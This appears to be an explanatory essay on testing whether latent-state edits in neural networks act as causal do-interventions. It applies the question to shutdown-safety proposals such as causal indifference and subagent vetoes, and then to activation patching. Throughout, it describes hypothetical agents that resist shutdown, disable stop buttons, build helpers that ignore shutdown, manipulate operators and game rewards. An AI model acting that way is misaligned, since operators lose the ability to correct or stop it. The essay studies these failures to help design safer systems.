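# Testing whether an edit to a neural network's internal state acts as a do-intervention

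## Setting a variable versus learning its value, in the world and in a network

In the theory of causation, a do-intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from whatever normally determines it, and leaves every other causal relation alone. Researchers seem to do much the same thing to a neural network when they pause it partway through a computation, overwrite some of its internal activations, and let the computation continue. Experiments can test whether such an edit is a do-intervention, which depends on what those activations represent.

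Some proposals for making AI agents safe to shut down, such as causal indifference, require an agent to evaluate its plans under a do-intervention on its shutdown button, so that the button's state gives the agent no evidence about why anyone would press it. A learned world model has no separate equation for the button that an engineer could replace, so overwriting part of the model's internal state may be the only way to perform the intervention.

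### A worried operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one function for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. Take three variables that can each be 0 or 1: W (the operator is worried), B (the button is down) and S (the system shuts down). Their functions are:

- W is 1 with probability 0.2, by noise alone.
- For B, draw a number U at random between 0 and 1. With a worried operator, B = 1 if U is below 0.9. With an unworried one, B = 1 only if U is below 0.05.
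- S = B.

Suppose someone walks in and finds the button down. Updating on that observation is conditioning, and it changes beliefs about the causes of B as well as its effects:

P(B = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22

P(W = 1 | B = 1) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that a technician who knows nothing of the operator's mood wedges the button down. This is do(B = 1). It replaces the function for B by the constant 1 and leaves the functions for W and S, and the noise, as they were. W still comes from its own function, so

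P(W = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.2

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls the replacement a "mini-surgery" on the model and gives a formula for computing the same number from the ordinary probabilities. The formula divides the probability of each case with the button down by the probability that B would take that value given its causes. This gives 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2 for the worried operator and 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 for the unworried one.

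Observation and intervention both give S = 1 here and differ only in what they imply about the cause. Checking only whether shutdown follows therefore cannot show which of the two took place.

A decision can depend on whether someone conditions on an action or treats it as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20. If she conditions on eating a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, against 0.12 if she conditions on abstaining, so she should abstain. If she treats eating as an intervention, the probability is 0.26 whether or not she eats the banana, so she should eat it. Pearl's examples of the mistake of conditioning on one's own action include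 people who avoid the doctor to make themselves less likely to be ill.

### Backtracking

Backtracking means treating a value set by an intervention as evidence about its usual causes. Suppose the operator is calm, U is 0.5, and the button is up. Under do(B = 1), the operator stays calm, U stays 0.5, and the system shuts down. Someone who backtracks assumes the old function for B still holds, so they have to explain the press. Either the operator was worried, in which case U can still be 0.5 because that is below 0.9, or the operator was calm and U was below 0.05.

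That reasoning is sound as diagnosis and goes wrong only as an answer to a question about an intervention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives it a formal theory, in which the actual and imagined worlds share their causal laws but may differ in their background conditions. The size of the error is hard to bound in advance. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that full backtracking may revise ancestors, noise terms and descendants, including ones that play no part in producing the supposed value. Testing a network for backtracking therefore requires checking more than W.

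### World models, latent states and probes

A world model is a network trained to predict how an environment will develop. Its latent state is the vector of internal activations that encode its information about the current situation. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes a world model using two functions. The first turns the history of observations and actions into a latent state z, and the second gives the probabilities of the next latent state from z and the next action.

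In a rollout, the second part takes its own predicted latent state as its next input, with no new observation from the environment, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes. A planner can then compare plans without acting. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) scores a plan by a cost on the last latent state of its rollout. To make such a planner evaluate a plan as though the button were down, we have to change what the latent state carries. A doctored camera image with the button down would also do that, but because the network learned from images of real presses, it may infer worry from the image, which is the inference the intervention was meant to block.

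To find out what a latent state carries, researchers use probes. A probe is a small model, often just a linear function, that they train to read a variable's value from activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. Its network turns camera images into motor commands, and somewhere in between a simple function of the activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. (They use "world model" for the floor plan itself. Here the term means the whole predicting network.)

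A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the activations are split into two halves, one half encodes the floor plan, and the later layers depend only on the other. Ruling this out requires changing the activations and observing the output. They cite a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked how favourable the review was. Human labellers judged the continuations to be negative when the neuron was fixed at 0 and positive when it was fixed at 1. This shows that the neuron influences sentiment, but the edit may also have changed something else about the implied reviewer.

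A world model can make excellent predictions and still have the wrong causal structure, as the operator example shows. Suppose a second causal model reverses the arrow between worry and button. B is 1 with probability 0.22 by noise alone, W is then 1 with probability 0.82 if the button is down and about 0.026 if it is up, and S = B as before. Up to rounding, every combination of W, B and S has the same probability as in the first model, so logs in which only the operator touches the button fit both models equally well. But do(B = 1) now gives worry a probability of 0.82. Kim states the general point as a proposition that predicting observed transitions does not determine what would happen under other actions, unless the training adds interventions or causal assumptions.

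In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) tested models on a synthetic system with four objects in a ring and three nuisance variables. During training, a hidden context made the nuisance variables move together with the action (correlation 0.95). One model had a component that assigned each action to a single variable. On test data with the correlation reversed, the component assigned every action to a nuisance variable instead of the object the action pushed. Resani and Shi then trained the model on pairs of runs that started from the same saved simulator state and differed only in the action, using the variables that responded immediately as a training signal. After this training, the component chose the right object in 99.95% of cases. The model with the lowest prediction error in the comparison had no component for locating the action, so prediction error would have been a poor guide to which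 model located it correctly.

### Two routes to one answer

A neural network is a structural causal model in which each activation is a function of earlier activations. Overwriting an activation replaces its function with a constant. Earlier activations keep their values, and the network computes later ones as usual. Overwriting an activation is therefore always a do-intervention on the network's computation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate these variables with perfect precision, which is impossible with the weather or an economy.

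None of that guarantees a do-intervention on the button. The activations are one set of variables and the button, the worry and the shutdown are another, and what connects them is a decoder that turns latent states into values of W, B and S. The edit matches do(B = 1) if two routes lead to the same place:

- edit the latent state, run the network on, and decode the result;
- decode the unedited state, apply do(B = 1) in the causal model, and compute what follows.

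As an equation, with z for the latent state:

decode(run(edit(z))) = outcome of do(B = 1) in the causal model, starting from decode(z)

If the world or the network involves chance, both routes must use the same noise, or else the comparison is between two probability distributions. Geiger and colleagues state the condition for a whole set of interventions, so agreement on one state and one value is not enough. Because real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version, in which the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between the two answers and how often to try each intervention, then reports a summary such as the average distance.

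An edit can easily fail as an intervention, even when the latent state carries W, B and S on three separate coordinates. Suppose an engineer averages the latent states with the button down, subtracts the average of those with the button up, and adds the difference to a state whenever the button is supposed to be down. The difference is 1 on the button coordinate and 0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79 on the worry coordinate, because most real presses come from worried operators. Added to the state of a calm day, the edit puts the button down and makes the operator mostly worried. Averaged over all button-up states, it gives a worry of exactly 0.82, the same answer as conditioning on the button being down. The arithmetic is correct, but the edit backtracks by changing worry, which an intervention on the button would leave unchanged.

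### What the definition requires of an edit

Under do(B = 1) exactly one function changes. Four requirements follow from that.

1. *The variable takes the set value.* The function for B is now the constant 1, so B must decode as 1 whatever the starting state was.
2. *Its causes are unaffected.* The function for W has the same inputs as before, so W keeps its value: a calm operator stays calm.
3. *Its effects follow by the usual mechanisms.* The function for S is the old one with a new input, so S must be whatever that function gives for B = 1.
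4. *Everything else stays the same.* A variable that is neither cause nor effect of B keeps its value. If worried operators also tend to phone a colleague, wedging the button down makes no phone ring. All functions other than the one for B stay in force.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) states, for the general case, that an intervention on a variable in a causal model can affect only its descendants. The second and fourth requirements both rest on this fact. They are worth keeping separate because changes in the variable's causes indicate backtracking, while changes in other non-descendants may only mean that the edit was imprecise.

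An intervention on the button must also affect the shutdown variable S only "by the usual mechanisms". The engineer's difference vector violates this because it has a 1 on the shutdown coordinate too. Adding it sets S directly, so S would decode as 1 even if the network had never learned that the button causes anything. To detect this, the test can start from a situation in which someone has cut the cable between button and machine, where a true do-intervention on the button leaves S at 0.

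Other work uses similar lists. Resani and Shi give their model a separate training signal for each of four things: what difference an action makes, which variable it acts on first, which others it then affects, and which it should leave unchanged. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) evaluates edits on target, preservation, physical validity and specificity.

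### Setting once and holding

A world that develops over time has a separate B for every step, so do(B = 1) could mean two things. It could replace the function for B at one chosen step, as in *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022), or at every step from some point on. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) take the second reading in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*. Their example is a population of wolves that someone holds at a fixed number for all time by killing the surplus and bringing in replacements. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) extends this to interventions that force a variable to follow a chosen trajectory.

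The two readings can give very different results. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) uses a system in which Y at each step is β times the last X, plus γ times the last Y, plus noise. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and let X otherwise be zero. Setting X to 1 for a single step raises Y by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards zero. Holding X at 1 raises Y to β / (1 − γ) = 2 and keeps it there. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, show the same with a model tumour. Cutting its volume by 60% once only delays its growth, and it still reaches the size it would have reached anyway.

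Some cases fall in between. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention that pulls a variable towards a target at every step with a chosen force. It becomes the do-operator only as the force grows without limit. A latent edit that nudges the state towards "button down" at each step of a rollout is probably best thought of as such a pull, which the network's own dynamics can counteract.

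What happens to the shutdown button after do(B = 1) at one step depends on the hardware. If the button springs back, the operator's mood decides its position at the next step, and a rollout in which the button comes up again is correct. If it latches, the same rollout is an error. Before comparing the two routes, an experimenter has to state which button the causal model describes and whether the edit happens once or at every step. Even one step may need several edits, since, as Li and colleagues note, several layers of a transformer may read and write the same information.

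Backtracking can also happen after the step at which the edit is made. An edit can set the button B to pressed and leave the operator's worry W at 0 at that step, but the network can then change W one step later, because pressed buttons went with worried operators in its training data. The operator's causal model has no arrow from B to W at any later step, so for the edit to count as an intervention, the decoded worry must match that of the unedited rollout until the end.

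## Shutdown proposals that need a do-intervention on the button

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do little for the goal once it is off. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows why simple rewards do not fix this. In a grid world, an agent's path to a target crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent first detours to press the button. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

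Both detours raise the agent's score because they change the probability of a shutdown request. The proposals below make the agent score its plans with the request, or the button, fixed by a do-intervention, so no plan can gain by making shutdown more or less likely.

### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the shutdown problem as a causal chain, D1 → H → D2 → S → U:

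- D1 is the system's first decision, which may influence the human.
- H is the human's request, with 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "carry on".
- D2 is the system's decision about whether to comply.
- S is 0 if the system has shut down, along with any subagents it has created.
- U is the human's utility.

Shutdown is 0 in this notation, whereas a pressed button was 1 in the operator example. The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time someone spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, which involves D1 and H. It could also open a new chat window after the user has asked, which involves D2 and S. D2 is separate from S because a system may decide to comply and still fail to shut down if it has already created subagents that keep running.

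An older method, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives, set so that the agent loses nothing from the request. The agent therefore makes its first decision by maximising E[R^N | H = 1], where R^N is the reward for its normal task and H = 1 means that no shutdown is requested. It plans as though no request could come, so it does not prepare for one.

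Suppose the agent can build one of two helpers. The stubborn helper earns 11 on the normal task and never shuts down, while the obedient one earns 10 and shuts down on request. Under utility indifference, the agent builds the stubborn helper because it earns more, and the agent's first decision ignores the case where shutdown is requested (H = 0).

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, chooses the policy that maximises

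E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)]

where R^S is a reward for shutting down, for instance 0 if S = 0 and −k otherwise. The stubborn helper now scores 11 − k and the obedient one 10, so any penalty k above 1 favours the obedient one. Bribing the operator to keep quiet only costs money. The bribe changes how likely H = 0 is, and neither term contains that probability.

*Stop buttons and causal graphs* arrives at the same design by a different route. Its agent has to fill a cauldron and has a stop button whose circuit breaker is broken. If the designer deletes the inputs to the button's node in the agent's causal graph and fixes the node at "not pressed", the agent leaves the breaker alone, since mending it looks like wasted effort. If the designer fixes the node at 50% pressed and 50% not, the agent will spend a little effort to mend the breaker and learn whether the button is pressed.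 The agent still has no reason to avoid pressing the button, so it may well step on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

Carey and Everitt prove a guarantee for causal indifference. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it has three properties. It is obedient: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. It keeps the human vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse for them than stopping. And it is cautious: shutting down would not harm the human on average. The proposition is that, for some k, causal indifference returns a shutdown instructable policy, provided that

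1. for every k above some threshold, the policies that maximise the objective keep the human vigilant and are cautious;
2. at least one obedient policy exists.

To prove that the agent obeys, let η be the largest absolute value that the first term can take. A disobedient policy fails to shut down under do(H = 0) with some positive probability p, so it scores at most η − kp. An obedient policy scores at least −η. With finitely many policies, the engineer can choose k large enough that kp exceeds 2η for every disobedient policy. Every obedient policy then scores higher than every disobedient one.

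The corresponding proposition for utility indifference requires more assumptions and proves a weaker result. Obedience must still be possible after any first decision the agent might prefer, a condition the stubborn helper violates. Both instructions must also have some chance of occurring, and shutdown must be harmless under every policy. The result covers only requests that might arrive under the chosen policy, while obedience under do(H = 0) also covers requests that the policy would have prevented.

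The intervention in causal indifference removes one motive for misleading the operator, which is to change the request. The first condition makes the strong assumption that no other motive will lead the system to mislead the operator. Carey and Everitt give a case where one does. An operator prefers shutdown or continuation with equal probability, and asks for what they prefer unless the system manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask for it. If manipulation also earns the system a small reward of its own, a causally indifferent system manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request results. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down.

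The objective also doesn't reward telling the operator the truth. Under do(H = 1) and do(H = 0), the request is the same however much the operator knows, so informing them has no benefit and may have a downside.

### Two subagents with a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell split the agent into two subagents, one with a utility function u1 for the normal task and one with a utility function u2 that rewards shutting down. The agent acts once, someone presses the button or does not, and then the agent observes the button and acts again.

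- The first subagent maximises E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The second maximises E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations].

Both have to agree on each action. Otherwise the agent takes a default action chosen in advance.

The first subagent evaluates plans as though the button were certain to stay up, and the second as though it were certain to be pressed, so each is willing to give up all control in the case it treats as impossible. They therefore agree that the first will take over if the button stays up and the second if it is pressed. Until then, the veto protects the option of shutting down. For example, a plan to build a helper that pursues only u1 would probably lower E[u2 | do(button = pressed)] below its value under the default action, so the second subagent would block it.

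For a button that someone could press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell add one subagent for each possible moment of the first press. The subagent for step T assumes the button is up at every step before T and down at T, and another assumes it stays up forever. In a learned world model, each subagent would need an edit that holds the button in place throughout the rollout, as well as the single edit that presses it.

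If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may veto everything unless u2 rewards something better than doing nothing. A commenter on the proposal also suggests that this subagent would block any investment with an immediate loss and a later gain, since it expects shutdown before the gain arrives. Wentworth replies that u2 need not value those losses and gains as u1 does, which leaves whoever writes u2 to solve the problem.

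### A lottery that separates do from conditioning

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* objected that the subagents would still manipulate the button. In the commenter's example, someone has entered the agent in a lottery, and winning would bring a large payoff and make the agent harder to shut down. The commenter argued that both subagents would like a plan in which nobody presses the button after a win.

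Let a win have probability 0.5 and pay 10, and let the button go down with probability 0.5, independently of the lottery. The four combinations then have probability 0.25 each. With the button up, the agent has won half the time:

E[pay | unpressed] = 0.5 × 10 = 5

Now suppose the agent arranges that the button is never pressed after a win. All the winning cases, with total probability 0.5, now have the button up. Half the losing cases, with probability 0.25, do too:

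E[pay | unpressed] = (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 6.67

The arrangement has moved wins into the group of cases over which the first subagent averages, without making a win more likely. The second subagent also gains. If shutdown always succeeds after a loss but only half the time after a win, the chance that shutdown succeeds given a press rises from 0.75 to 1, because the button is no longer pressed after a win.

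Under the do-operator both gains disappear. do(button = unpressed) puts the button up in all four cases, whatever arrangements the agent has made, so

E[pay | do(unpressed)] = 0.5 × 10 = 5

with or without the arrangement. The second subagent's figure likewise stays at 0.75. Wentworth replied that the objection had treated the do-operator as an ordinary conditional, and the commenter agreed.

Utility indifference, in the form Carey and Everitt analyse, conditions on H = 1, so it is open to the same trick. A conditioning agent can do even better by setting up a device that presses the button after every loss. The button then stays unpressed only after wins, and E[pay | unpressed] rises to 10.

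The lottery example shows how a faulty edit could mislead a planner that runs on a learned world model. Suppose the edit backtracks, as the difference vector did with the operator's worry, and adjusts the lottery result because wins and unpressed buttons go together in the agent's plan. The edit would then give 6.67 instead of the correct 5, and the planner would have a reason to manipulate the button even though its designers wrote "do" in the objective.

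### Taylor's two problems

Some faults would remain even if the edit were perfect. Taylor described two of them, using a button with a hidden three-sided die inside. With a tiny probability ε, a mechanism blocks the button so nobody can press it, and with the same probability, a mechanism presses it. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent receives its normal utility only if the mechanism blocked the button, its shutdown utility only if the mechanism pressed it, and nothing otherwise. Since the agent sees the button but not the die, it has to behave well in general to do well in the rare cases that count.

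The die performs the do-intervention physically. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines a general version called a causal counterfactual. Its example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Without a correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The fix is to count the drinks reward only for the 1% of guests whose identity cards a human happens to check, and to base it on what the card shows. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. The method requires that the agent cannot influence the chosen events, and that each event is statistically independent of the reward it switches on.

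The agent makes bad bets because it treats the button as independent of its causes, even when trading with others. In the operator example, suppose a ticket pays 1 if the operator turns out to be worried, and the seller refunds the price if the button goes down. The ticket matters only when the button stays up, and the true probability of worry is then about 0.026. The agent instead uses the probability under do(B = 0), which is 0.2. It will therefore pay 0.15 for the ticket, expecting to gain 0.05, but will lose about 0.12 on average when the button stays up. A better-informed trader can keep selling it such tickets until it runs out of money.

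Letting the agent keep accurate beliefs and use the intervention only for planning does not avoid this, because plans determine which bets the agent accepts. Wentworth defends the proposal partly by arguing that the do-operator belongs to the planning machinery and that agents that follow causal decision theory always act as though an altered model were true. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the effect on betting by comparing an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one that has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds.

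Some comments on the proposal suggest that corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction, may have to be somewhat inefficient, so losing some bets may be acceptable. Others reject this because they think the shutdown problem requires an agent at least as capable as an ordinary one. Wentworth suggests adding a third subagent that uses the unaltered world model and cares only about making money on bets inside the agent, so that its trades would correct the prices. Wentworth had no argument either way about whether this subagent would restore a motive to influence the button. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* now carries a note from its author calling the design obsolete because it makes the wrong side bets.

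A correct do-intervention on the button can give the agent a motive to manipulate its operator that conditioning would not. Under do(B = 0) the button stays up even when a worried operator pushes it, and an operator who sees nothing happen will try something else. Taylor's example is bombs, but a simpler one is cutting the power. Suppose the operator worries with probability 0.2 and always cuts the power when worried, and the task is worth 10 if the power stays on and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. If manipulating the operator into staying calm reduces the payoff by 1, the agent expects 9 and so manipulates. An agent that merely conditioned on the button being up would have put the chance of worry at 0.026, expected about 9.7, and left the operator alone.

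The operators could promise to do nothing else if the button fails, which Taylor considered brittle and unrealistic. Taylor attributed both problems to the agent caring only about rare or imaginary cases, in which the link between the button and people's intentions is broken. Taylor was unsure whether some indifference method could work without such cases.

Hudson's method avoids an intervention on the button. It lets the agent refuse requests without losing reward, and scores each action by the long-run reward it would bring if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going to the disabling button then wastes time, because the agent can already refuse, and accepting scores higher than refusing by exactly the bonus. Because the agent can actually refuse, it can learn the consequences of refusal from experience without editing a world model. The score still counts reward from a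 future that an accepted shutdown would cut short, and the method does not strictly discourage the agent from blocking requests when it can do so without losing reward.

### Which variable to set

So far "the button" has stood for several things that usually go together: the operator's worry, the request, the signal from the button, and the shutdown itself. Intervening on any of them removes the agent's reason to influence that variable or to protect what comes earlier in the chain, while everything later still affects the score. The choice of variable therefore determines which parts of the shutdown system the agent has a reason to keep working.

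If the engineer sets whether the operator wants the system to stop, the request, the button press and the shutdown all follow by their usual mechanisms. Locking the door between the operator and the button would lower the agent's score in the case where the operator wants a shutdown, so the agent has a reason to leave it open. Taylor's second problem also shrinks, because in the case where the agent carries on, nobody wants to stop it. However, the agent's bad bets would now be about what causes worry, because it would plan as though nothing it did could alarm anyone. A person's wish is also harder to define than the position of a button, and probably harder to find in a latent state.

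Carey and Everitt set H, the shutdown request, which need not involve a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) likewise replaces the button with a general shutdown request. This covers spoken and typed instructions, but the operator's ability to make a request is causally upstream of H, so the agent has no reason to preserve it.

*The button and its signal.* Wentworth and Lorell set the state of the button. Wentworth confirms that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button, since that subagent assumes a press whatever happens to the hardware. The hope is that the other subagent will not bother to remove it, since it assumes there will be no press. A commenter pointed out that the wire from the button to the agent also matters. If the intervention sets the button, the agent may want to tamper with the wire. If it sets the wire's signal to the agent, the agent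 may copy itself without the part that carries the signal, because it assumes the signal will come anyway. Wentworth answers the first case by saying that both subagents expect the button to be in the state they want, so both want an accurate reading of it.

Setting the shutdown variable S would defeat the purpose of causal indifference. R^S rewards the agent for S = 0, and under do(S = 0) every plan would earn that reward, including one with the stubborn helper. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) does change what follows a button press. Its agent plans in an imagined world where someone can press the stop button but the press has no effect on what the agent can do afterwards. This removes the direct incentive to prevent a press, and a separate mechanism stops the real agent.

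Even when no intervention sets S, the world model has to represent S correctly, or the second term of causal indifference rewards the wrong behavior. Carey and Everitt note that shutdown is hard to define for advanced systems. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. If a latent variable tracked only whether the main program was running, the agent would get full reward for shutting down while the other agents kept working.

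All of these proposals assume that the chosen variable exists in the agent's model and that someone can set it. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* starts from a module that has already produced a causal graph with a node for the button. Wentworth and Lorell's unsolved problems include how to make the subagents' idea of "pressed" match the operator's, and how to keep the intervention working as the subagents learn more. This is harder with a network trained on ordinary logs, where worry, request, signal and shutdown nearly always occur together. The network's latent state may not represent them separately, so an edit meant for one may change all four.

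## Swapping activations in a network that adds three numbers

Experimenters can test whether a network represents a quantity separately enough for them to set it on its own. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The network always gets the sum right. The hypothesis concerns how it does so: it first computes P = x + y, and then adds z. As a structural causal model, this is two functions:

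P = x + y
output = P + z

The test needs a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, P is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Setting P to 9 in the base and leaving z at 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12, which differs from both the base's answer (6) and the source's (15).

The experimenter then makes the corresponding change to the network. They pick a site, a group of activations that might carry P, and save its values while the network processes the source. They then run the network on the base, overwrite the site with the saved values, and let the computation finish. This is called an interchange intervention. If the network outputs 12, the result agrees with the hypothesis.

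### Two adders with identical activations

Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a small adder whose middle layer holds three numbers:

- h1 = x + y
- h2 = x + y + z
- h3 = z

This network, Network A, outputs h2. Since h1 equals P, a probe would read P from it without error. The layer is (3, 6, 3) for the base and (9, 15, 6) for the source. Replacing the base's h1 with the source's changes the base's layer to (9, 6, 3), but the output is still 6. The hypothesis that Network A stores P at h1 and uses it there is therefore false.

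Network B differs from Network A only in its output weights, which make the output h1 + h3. It gives the same sum as Network A for every input. The same swap again produces (9, 6, 3) in the middle layer, but the output is 9 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

A single activation swap can distinguish the two networks. A probe on the middle layer could not, because their activations there are identical, and neither could comparing their answers on ordinary inputs.

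### All pairs, and the share that agree

One agreeing pair is weak evidence. The full condition is that for every base (x, y, z) and every source (x′, y′, z′),

output on the base, with the site taken from the source = x′ + y′ + z

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so this covers a million swaps. If the corresponding condition also holds for z and its own site, Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that the causal model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

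Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define this relation in general in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the journal version of their theory. Each variable of the causal model has its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and some activations may belong to no group. For each group, a function translates the activations into a value of the variable. The causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every edit to whole groups that has a translation, translating the edited network's activations gives every variable the same value as the matching intervention on the causal model. This is the agreement between two routes described earlier.

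The condition also covers edits to several variables at once. Taking P from (4, 5, 6) and z from (7, 0, 1) should make the adder output 9 + 1 = 10. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of sources. The journal version has a worked example with only 81 inputs, which allows 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 81³ = 531,441 of a base with two.

For trained networks, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps in which the network's output equals the causal model's prediction. The table lists four swaps for each of three sites. The pair in the third row comes from the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method.

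| Base | Source | Predicted output | Network A, swap h1 | Network A, swap h2 | Network B, swap h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 14 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 5) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **IIA** | | | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |

Network A scores 25% even though the swapped site has no effect on its output. In the last row, base and source have the same x + y, so under the hypothesis the swap should not change the output, and swapping an unused site never does. Base and source have the same x + y in 6.7% of all one million pairs.

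The problem is much worse when there are fewer possible outputs. In the operator example, the button is down with probability 0.22, so it is in the same position in two randomly drawn situations with probability 0.22² + 0.78² ≈ 0.66, and a site with no influence on shutdown would have an IIA of about 66%. An IIA means little without the score that an unused site would get on the same pairs.

The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can perform its task with perfect accuracy and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. It also describes interchange intervention training, a way to raise IIA by training the network on swapped runs, with the causal model's outputs as the correct labels.

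### Activation patching without a prediction

Activation patching covers any replacement of activations during a run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the common variants:

- Zero ablation overwrites the site with zeros.
- Mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset.
- Noise patching adds random noise to the input's embeddings (the vectors that stand for its words), then restores the original activations at one site to find out whether the original answer comes back.
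- Noising copies activations from a run on a different, "corrupted" input into a normal run, to find sites that the behaviour needs.
- Denoising copies from the normal run into the corrupted one, to find sites that are enough to restore the behaviour.

For example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter can copy activations into this run from the model's run on "The Louvre is in" and measure whether the answer moves towards "Paris". The second prompt determines what the experimenter can learn. Copying from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt, but would reveal nothing about landmarks.

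The choice of replacement matters too. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers averages and activations from other runs to zeros and noise, since zeros and noise can push a network far from its usual activations.

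All of these variants can show that a site affects the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), overwriting h2 with zero in Network A changes the output from 6 to 0, and overwriting h1 with zero in Network B changes it from 6 to 3. Both sites affect the output, but only h1 in Network B plays the role of P. Swapping h2 in Network A changes the output in every row of the table but never gives the predicted number.

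In ordinary patching, a patch that has no effect is also ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, even though C depends on A. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone in a normal run does nothing, because B still activates C. An interchange intervention avoids this ambiguity when the causal model contains the right rule, because the model then predicts which swaps should change nothing.

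The terminology is unsettled. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching, while *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes "activation patch" for any edit to hidden activations and "interchange intervention" for setting variables to the values they take on a source input. The important distinction here is whether a causal model specified the expected output in advance.

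That prediction connects the experiment to the do-operator. In the causal model, do(P = 9) replaces the function x + y with the constant 9, while z keeps its base value and is still added, giving 12. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on finding such sites, writes the swap itself in do-notation, as an intervention on the network's own activations. That the swap is also a do-intervention on P is a further claim, which can be tested only if someone has worked out what do(P = 9) implies. Zero ablations are usually done without such a calculation. In Network B, a zero at h1 happens to mean P = 0. If the network stored P + 5 there and subtracted 5 later, the same zero would mean P = −5, which no pair of digits can produce.

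### Language inference in 2021

Geiger, Lu and colleagues then tested trained networks on a language task. Each example is a pair of sentences built from templates, and the network must classify the first as entailing the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. The program that labels the examples works from the bottom of a tree to the top. It compares matching words, then combines the results into relations between matching phrases, such as the two object noun phrases, until it has a relation between the whole sentences. The researchers took their causal models from this tree.

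They compared BERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on this task, with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that they trained from scratch. Both fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but on a hard test set BERT got 88.5% right and the BiLSTM 46.3%. They wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

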